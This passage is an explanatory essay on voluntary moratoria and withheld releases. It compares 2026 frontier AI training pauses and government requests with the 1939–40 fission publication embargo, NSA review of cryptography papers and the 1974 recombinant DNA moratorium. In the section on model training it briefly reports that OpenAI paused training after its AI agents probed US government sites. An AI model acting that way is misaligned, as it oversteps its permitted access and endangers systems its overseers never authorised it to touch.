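# Voluntary moratoria and requests to withhold frontier AI releases: who complies, and how anyone can tell

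## What is asked for, and what counts as complying

A voluntary moratorium is a halt to a defined activity that people agree on or impose on themselves, although no law requires it. Biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and governments have at times suspended nuclear tests. A request to withhold something is similar. In 1939, some physicists asked colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission. In 2026, companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, adopted both practices. Two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused or postponed training and held back products.

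Newspapers tend to call any moratorium or withheld release a "pause". Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of such decisions, uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment, and treats delay as something milder. By that standard, nearly every AI case so far is a delay. But a two-week delay can be full compliance if the request was for two weeks, so compliance has to be judged against the wording of the request.

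### Moratoria, requests, pledges and orders

In a withholding request, someone asks an author not to publish a result or a company not to release a product. The request has no legal force and, unlike a moratorium on the work itself, allows the research to continue. In June 2026, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners first, with the government approving access customer by customer. OpenAI went along with the request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he did not want to work this way in the long term.

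A conditional pledge is a promise to stop if something happens later. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until mitigations Y are in place. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice out of the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to get hold of a copy. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it. Companies accepted a looser version at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* commits them, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks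 below thresholds set in advance.

A company gives up little by signing such a pledge, and it can neither keep nor break the promise to stop until the condition is met, by which time the text may have changed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy sets capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were still missing. The company therefore fell short of its 2023 text but kept to its own revision. An outsider does better to judge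 a company by the wording in place when others began relying on it, and to record any later revision as a change to the pledge.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's coming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its own safety framework. By Carnegie Endowment's reading, the framework as it stood in 2024 required a pause in further development once a model reached "Critical". OpenAI paused part of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time.

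A legal order differs from all of these because disobeying it brings penalties, so obedience reveals little about anyone's willingness to hold back. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first made a request: it "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models but was unsuccessful".

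OpenAI received its request about GPT-5.6 within weeks of that order. Mondaq's *License To Model*, a legal commentary, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the government's framework, which it describes as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The GPT-5.6 case still counts as a withholding request, since no law compelled OpenAI to comply. But OpenAI's consent is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a request made without such a threat.

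Much of what AI companies signed in 2026 falls under none of these headings. Axios observed that the companies prefer the word "pacing". In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the means to slow down if necessary. Fortune (2026) counted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for a slower pace but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump described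 it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and neither it nor the July statement requires signatories to slow their training.

### Five features of any stop

Five features describe a stop, whatever its legal form: who asks for it, who must act, what it covers, how long it lasts and what ends it.

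The request may come from a government, from the party that would have to act, or from people with no power over the work. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* describes a 2023 open letter signed by hundreds of AI experts, entrepreneurs and scientists. Hardly any of them could have stopped a training run. The party that must act is usually whoever does the work, but sometimes it is a gatekeeper whose consent the work needs, such as a journal, a funder or a cloud provider. A company can accept or refuse a request for itself, but nobody can accept one on behalf of an industry. The "Pacing the Frontier" signers argued that no company or country can slow things down alone.

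The hardest question is which systems a request covers. The 2023 letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so developers could keep working on anything weaker. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that capping the compute (chips and processing time) for a training run does not pause progress, even if the cap is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that, to limit final capabilities to the same degree, the minimum size of the chip clusters inspectors monitor would have to shrink by two-thirds each year. Even the most sweeping proposals have exceptions. The long global moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow narrow AI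 systems for biology and medicine from the start, and more later.

A party can also stop more than it was told to stop. The June order concerned foreign nationals. But Anthropic shut off Mythos and Fable for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

A stop can last until a set date, until some condition holds, or until somebody changes their mind. When OpenAI halted training for a second time in September 2026, it named no date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition OpenAI itself would judge. The signers of an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, reproduced in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*,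 wanted a prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it. They did not name anyone to decide when those conditions are met.

Finke describes a trade-off between ending a moratorium on a fixed date and ending it when a condition about risk is met. Anyone can verify that a date has passed, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the moratorium preparing to develop quickly once it ends. A condition about risk is closer to the moratorium's purpose but harder to verify. Finke reviewed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly regulate how one state may leave. Finke recommends combining the two approaches, with a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for going on.

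### How companies make and use a frontier model

A training pause stops some or all of the computation that sets a model's weights, the enormous collection of numbers that determines how it responds to any input. In pretraining, computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text. Amodei described this phase in 2024 as months of work on tens of thousands of specialized chips, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and computers adjust the weights further to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

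Employees are generally the first to use the model, and internal use can go on for a long time before any customer hears of it. In a limited release, the company gives access to selected outsiders. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026. According to Mondaq, only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies could test it. A public release opens the model to anyone, but the company normally keeps the weights and can still switch off the service. Going through these steps gradually and evaluating the model along the way is called staged deployment (Fortune, 2025).

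Publishing a model's weights is different because it cannot be undone. The Carnegie Endowment warns that anyone with a copy can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that developers lose control once the weights are published. A request to withhold weights is therefore useful only if it arrives before publication.

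These stages overlap. A company can pretrain one model while it runs reinforcement learning on another and sells a third, so stopping one stage does not stop the others. In August, for example, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining. In the autumn, Anthropic delayed an earlier stage. It moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a postponement of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Meanwhile, the company kept improving its reinforcement-learning environments and used its existing model, Claude, to write more secure software.

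Holding back a release prevents even less, because the developer can still use the model internally. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but never released it. According to the report, the company used it to generate training data and help score the outputs of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved significantly as a result. Customers therefore got much of the larger model's benefit without having access to it.

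A company can also pause internal use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused staff access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught. Formal rules cover internal use less fully. The risk procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases. This gap is a problem if *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is right that the stop must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model exists that could cause catastrophe merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and someone must also control its use.

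### Compliance and the restraint effect

Compliance means doing what was asked, within its scope and for its full term, whatever the motive. It is easily confused with the restraint effect, which is the part of the observed stop that would not have happened without the request or pledge.

Suppose that in March a group of scientists asks a laboratory to postpone an experiment for six months. The laboratory agrees in a press release, but it can't begin before October anyway, because a key instrument won't arrive until then. If it starts in October, it has complied fully without delaying its work. Had the instrument been due in June, complying would have delayed the experiment by three months, from June to September. A laboratory that was ready in March but started in July would have failed to comply, yet it would have delayed its experiment by four months, longer than in either of the other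 cases.

Measuring the effect of a request or pledge requires knowing what the developer would have done without it, and AI releases often slip for ordinary reasons. Claude 3.5 Opus was due in 2024, but by November, The Decoder reported, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point". OpenAI and Google were reportedly also struggling with delays and disappointing results. No request or pledge caused these delays, but if someone had called for a pause on the largest models that autumn, they would have looked like compliance.

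The same doubt applies to announced delays. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted Anthropic's postponement to January and that the company had acted to meet a higher standard. That may well be true, but the restraint effect still depends on whether Anthropic could otherwise have started in November, which the announcement alone cannot establish. Parties comply most readily when compliance demands little of them, so a record of kept pledges may partly reflect how easy those pledges were to keep.

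### Why the record flatters

Defection means continuing the activity while others hold back. Open defection enters the historical record at once, but historians count a secret defector among those who complied unless somebody finds out.

In a hypothetical moratorium among twenty laboratories, fifteen stop and five continue in secret. Over the next decade, two of the five are exposed. The recorded compliance rate is then 90 percent (18 of 20), but the true rate is 75 percent. False accusations could in principle bias the record the other way, but a party that really stopped is seldom recorded as having cheated. The overstatement is greatest for work that is easy to hide, and for recent cases, because leaks and the opening of archives take time.

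Finke assumes that under an AI agreement without strong enforcement, parties would comply mainly to avoid the damage to their reputation from a violation. Only those who get caught suffer that damage. Where detection is unlikely, parties therefore have more reason to cheat, and their cheating is less likely to appear in the record. A spotless record there deserves less trust than a mixed one in a field where outsiders can watch. Outsiders need a signal, something they can observe that is more likely if a party is complying than if it is not. A company's announcement that it has paused is a poor signal, since a company that had not paused could publish the same words. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who could in principle see whether training has stopped.

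## Scientific papers held back on request: nuclear fission and cryptography

In early 1939, within weeks of the discovery of nuclear fission, a few physicists began asking colleagues not to publish results on uranium. In fission, a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, which splits and releases energy. If each split also frees more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might run a power plant or set off a bomb. Nearly forty years later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to limit the publication of cryptography research.

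### Szilard's appeal and Joliot-Curie's refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also found secrecy alien to science.

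News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. When he raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while he thought it meant preparing for one.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work on fission. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered proposing that nobody publish if fission released neutrons and a chain reaction looked possible. The letter was more tentative. According to Weart, Szilard explained in it that bombs might follow and that physicists should perhaps prevent publication, and he promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about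 his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French team concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy, and Fermi agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

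A proper request finally went to Paris on March 31, in a telegram signed by the physicist Victor Weisskopf. Under the plan, authors would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, backed the plan, a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, joined in. Niels Bohr also went along, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could keep the secret.

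Joliot-Curie's team replied around April 5 that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard answered that those results concerned neutrons released seconds after fission, which were harmless. The final cable from Paris read, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now regards Joliot."

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributed the French refusal to one letter in *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined. Weart found several more reasons through interviews and archives. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed to be first to attract money for nuclear power. The team thought that a bomb was many years off and that privately circulated manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They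 also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact. As far as they knew, its only backers were two Central European refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them. By then Bohr had agreed and Fermi's papers were on hold, but the French had little way of knowing how far the agreement had spread.

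On April 7 the French team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which the journal printed on April 22. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Columbia had meanwhile given up and released its own papers after a delay of only weeks. Nearly everyone Szilard's circle approached had agreed to withhold results, but the French refusal defeated the effort because the French could supply the same facts the others withheld.

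### How the 1940 system worked

French, British and German physicists stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, and suggested paying young physicists extra because giving up publication would hurt them more than established physicists. In April 1940, an admiral at a committee meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

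Some physicists had already started withholding papers. Szilard wrote one that found a strong possibility of building a reactor from uranium and carbon, and asked the journal not to print it. *Physical Review* (1940) confirmed on February 14 that it would hold the manuscript until he released it. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In late May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. Without realizing it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked *Physical Review* to delay publishing his.

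On June 15, 1940, the same journal, *Physical Review*, published the first step of Turner's route in a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had produced element 93, later named neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium decays into plutonium, Turner's new element. Weart found that they had not connected their work with the fission problem, so they did not knowingly break the moratorium. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument over secrecy.

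By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better way to organize it. He had recently joined the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and proposed censorship there. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April, Weart to around the beginning of June. The council set up a publications committee, headed by Frank Jewett according to Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group passed the manuscripts around by mail, cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish those later, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

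The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission. The government took no part. Szilard's 1939 plan had also offered to protect priority, and Tate had supported it. But in 1940 the editors could stop a paper even if its author had never heard of the agreement, so Breit did not have to win over each laboratory. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Joliot-Curie's group was no longer a rival publisher, because France was falling and some of the group's members escaped to England.

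In January and March 1941, Berkeley chemists and physicists submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium to *Physical Review*. The first reported a suspected element 94 and the second confirmed it (APS News, 2024). The journal printed both only after the war, once Tate and the physicist Edward Condon agreed that further delay served "no useful purpose." The authors lost little credit by waiting, since McMillan and Glenn Seaborg shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

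### What the silence gave away

Outsiders could see that papers had stopped appearing, even though the censors hid their contents. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice because so little new research was free of secrecy.

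In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything, and *Physical Review* printed the finding. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 as physicists moved to war work, and Flerov, then training as an aircraft engineer, lobbied to revive it. The Nuclear Museum describes a seminar he gave in Kazan for that purpose and a letter to Igor Kurchatov, later the head of the Soviet bomb project. Looking through American journals, Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared. He inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own.

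Flerov was right about the American project, but the physicist Rudolf Peierls thought it unclear whether his letter alone would have made any difference. Peierls was reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained information about German work and a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a Soviet project in 1942, but it moved slowly until 1945.

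Silence in the journals is hard to use as a signal that scientists are withholding papers. In 1939 it might have reassured Joliot-Curie that his competitors were holding back, but in 1942 it led Flerov, an outsider, to conclude that the subject was worth pursuing. Silence is also ambiguous, because a field can go quiet when its scientists leave for other work, as the Soviet physicists had. Flerov interpreted it correctly because he knew how busy the field had been and how unlikely Americans were to lose interest in it.

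### Did the missing graphite figure mislead Germany?

The best-known claim that the embargo had an effect concerns graphite. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, then made the same request, and Fermi complied.

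Walther Bothe tested graphite in Germany in January 1941. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), he found that neutrons diffused about 35 centimeters through it instead of the correct 50 or so, judged graphite useless as a moderator, and the Germans dropped it. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart concluded that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

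Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, and concluded instead that Bothe's calculation contained an error but his graphite really was poor. Absorption is given in millibarns, a unit of area that represents the chance that a nucleus captures a passing neutron. Bothe calculated 9.2 millibarns for his Siemens graphite. With modern data, his measurements give about 7.7, still far above the 3.2 for pure carbon. The main reason was boron, a strong neutron absorber, which made up about seven parts per million of the Siemens material, more than in any graphite that Fermi's group considered.

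German scientists also discovered the boron in graphite without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle reported it in April 1941. An army review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because purer carbon seemed practically impossible to make. Siemens had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and German steelmakers badly needed coke of any kind. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42 and purified it further.

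Fermi's withheld value of 3.0 millibarns was itself unreliable. It was close to the truth, but Park and colleagues think he probably got there by mistake, and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German effort, had already predicted 3.0 from theory. Fermi's paper would have supported that prediction and shown Bothe that something was wrong with his sample. The Germans might then have looked for better coke earlier, but they would still have needed a source of it.

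Withholding papers therefore probably had little effect on the German decision about graphite. Withholding Turner's paper is more likely to have mattered, because its idea could be understood without any special material, although readers of the June letter from Berkeley already had the first step. Secrecy also kept information from allies. The French physicists who escaped to England favored heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

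### The NSA and the cryptographers

Until the 1970s the US government kept the most advanced cryptography classified (National Research Council, *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy*, 1996). That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public," according to its own declassified internal history.

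In spring 1977, NSA officials asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the cryptography research, for a say over grants. According to the NSA's own history, the NSF flatly refused to give it any control. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a compromise in which the NSF sent proposals to the NSA for comment but would not accept objections without reasons.

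That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting some of the papers at its upcoming cryptography symposium might break arms export law. He signed as a member of the institute and gave only his home address. The organizers held the symposium anyway. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give them legal backing, and the government took no action. The NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The internal history agrees that he sent the letter on his own but adds that he had been promoting the same legal argument inside the agency.

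The government then issued orders rather than requests. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to disclose how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders within the year.

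In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find an arrangement that both sides could accept. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had neither sought nor received security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons "to the extent feasible." An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the outcome or decline to take part.

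Davida, also a member of the group, was the only dissenter. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

Wallerstein reports that authors had submitted about 46 papers for review by 1982. The NSA raised security concerns about two of them and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. In 1989 an agency spokeswoman gave an approval rate of about 93 percent. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the review, planned as a two-year experiment, was still running. It also found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years and that there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on academic work. The review had also remained voluntary,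 although Davida had feared it would not.

These figures cover only papers that authors chose to submit. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year. If the total was close to that, 46 submissions in about two years would be roughly a quarter of the field's output. The authors most hostile to the NSA had the least reason to submit. The counts also leave out projects that researchers abandoned or never began. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published without its review.

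### Merkle's paper

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, wrote a paper in the late 1980s describing encryption designed to run quickly as ordinary software. The standard method of the time was slow without special hardware. Merkle's could encrypt four to eight million bits per second on a Sun workstation. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking an export license for a program, and that the NSA told the company it would prefer that the paper not be published. Xerox held the paper back.

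John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant, had a copy and posted the text on July 13, 1989 to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, which carried it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. In the accompanying message, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), he wrote that Xerox had distributed the paper for months without conditions before the NSA heard of it, and that no law allowed the government to suppress it. He also offered printed copies for $10, so that the paper would count as published and fall outside the export rules. He faced no criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue.

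The parties gave different accounts of the NSA's role. Gilmore wrote that the agency had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. A Xerox vice president said the company had made a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper, while Xerox insisted that the agency had asked it not to publish. Gilmore thought Merkle would like to see the work released, but stressed that Merkle had not asked him to post it. Merkle sent the network a short letter disagreeing with what Gilmore had done.

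Xerox did what the NSA wanted, but the paper became public anyway. A colleague reviewing it for Merkle gave it to Gilmore out of concern that the NSA had restricted its circulation, so the agency's objection helped cause the leak. Breit had relied on journals to hold papers back, but by 1989 one person with a network account could publish without them.

### Appeals from peers and from a state

Szilard could not threaten anyone and had almost nothing to offer, but he could explain exactly what he feared to people able to check his reasoning. The NSA had money, contracts and the implicit threat of legal action, but it often could not explain why a result was dangerous without revealing what it was trying to protect. Davida told Markoff in 1989 that the agency had "bullied the academic community," but other researchers found its concerns legitimate and the arrangement workable.

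This power makes Xerox's compliance hard to interpret, as with OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, because Xerox may have held the paper back only to protect its sales. By contrast, Turner held back his paper in 1940 without a request from any official body, although Szilard's hint of an official effort carried a little of the state's authority.

The two groups of scientists also differed over whether secrecy would make anyone safer. By June 1940 few American physicists wanted to help Germany understand fission, but many cryptographers believed that publication protected people, because businesses and individuals needed good codes. Wallerstein conceded that foreign agents might manipulate financial data and that too much secrecy about encryption could weaken the defense against them.

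Voluntary review in cryptography had unusual advantages. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and very few troublesome papers. The reviewing agency also understood the subject thoroughly because it used cryptography every day. He noted that other sciences lacked these features, which would make it far harder for a government to judge individual papers, as it had to with the influenza papers of 2011–12.

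## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. This request went further than those of Szilard and the NSA, who had asked scientists to keep results quiet. To copy recombinant DNA, scientists often attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome. They then grow the plasmid in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

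### From one planned experiment to a public request

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan in June 1971 during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, called Berg to object that the bacteria might carry tumor genes into people. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Berg consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone putting the DNA into bacteria. His group still joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in the test tube, but did not take that step.

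Within two years the work had become much easier. Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to join two plasmids and grow the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, and the participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs drafted a letter warning that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public (Singer and Soll, 1973). In the published version, they acknowledged that nobody had yet established a specific hazard, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*.

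The Academy asked Berg to lead a study committee. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids from Stanford, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them planned the tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history-of-science magazine Distillations, Berg recalled asking callers whether they had considered the dangers and finding that they had not. When his committee met in April 1974, Norton Zinder said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

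### What stopped and what went on

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on July 26. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was constructing new plasmids that might give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacterial strains that lacked it. This type also included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such plasmids already existed in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

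Other recombinant work could continue. The signers asked colleagues only to weigh "carefully" any plan to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, although researchers had already done this with frog DNA. Later summaries often leave out this distinction. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, for example, describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research as a whole.

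Even some specialists were unsure what the request covered. The signers urged scientists "not to initiate" experiments of the two types, which left it unclear whether work already under way should stop. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama read the request strictly and pledged to stop the Type 1 experiments he was doing. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson protested that the Americans had apparently banned his long-standing research. He had misunderstood the request, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from the text.

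The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The signers also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which in practice gave the moratorium an end date. About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met from February 24 to 27 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They soon found that they could not measure the risks. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped them make progress anyway by promoting biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's formula, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over."

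Only four or five people opposed the statement that followed. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the 1974 letter. Watson wanted the moratorium to end without the statement's detailed restrictions, and Cohen objected to endorsing wording he had not seen. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched experiments to four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and showers, and listed a few experiments that nobody should yet attempt.

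| Experiment | Request of July 1974 | Asilomar statement of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
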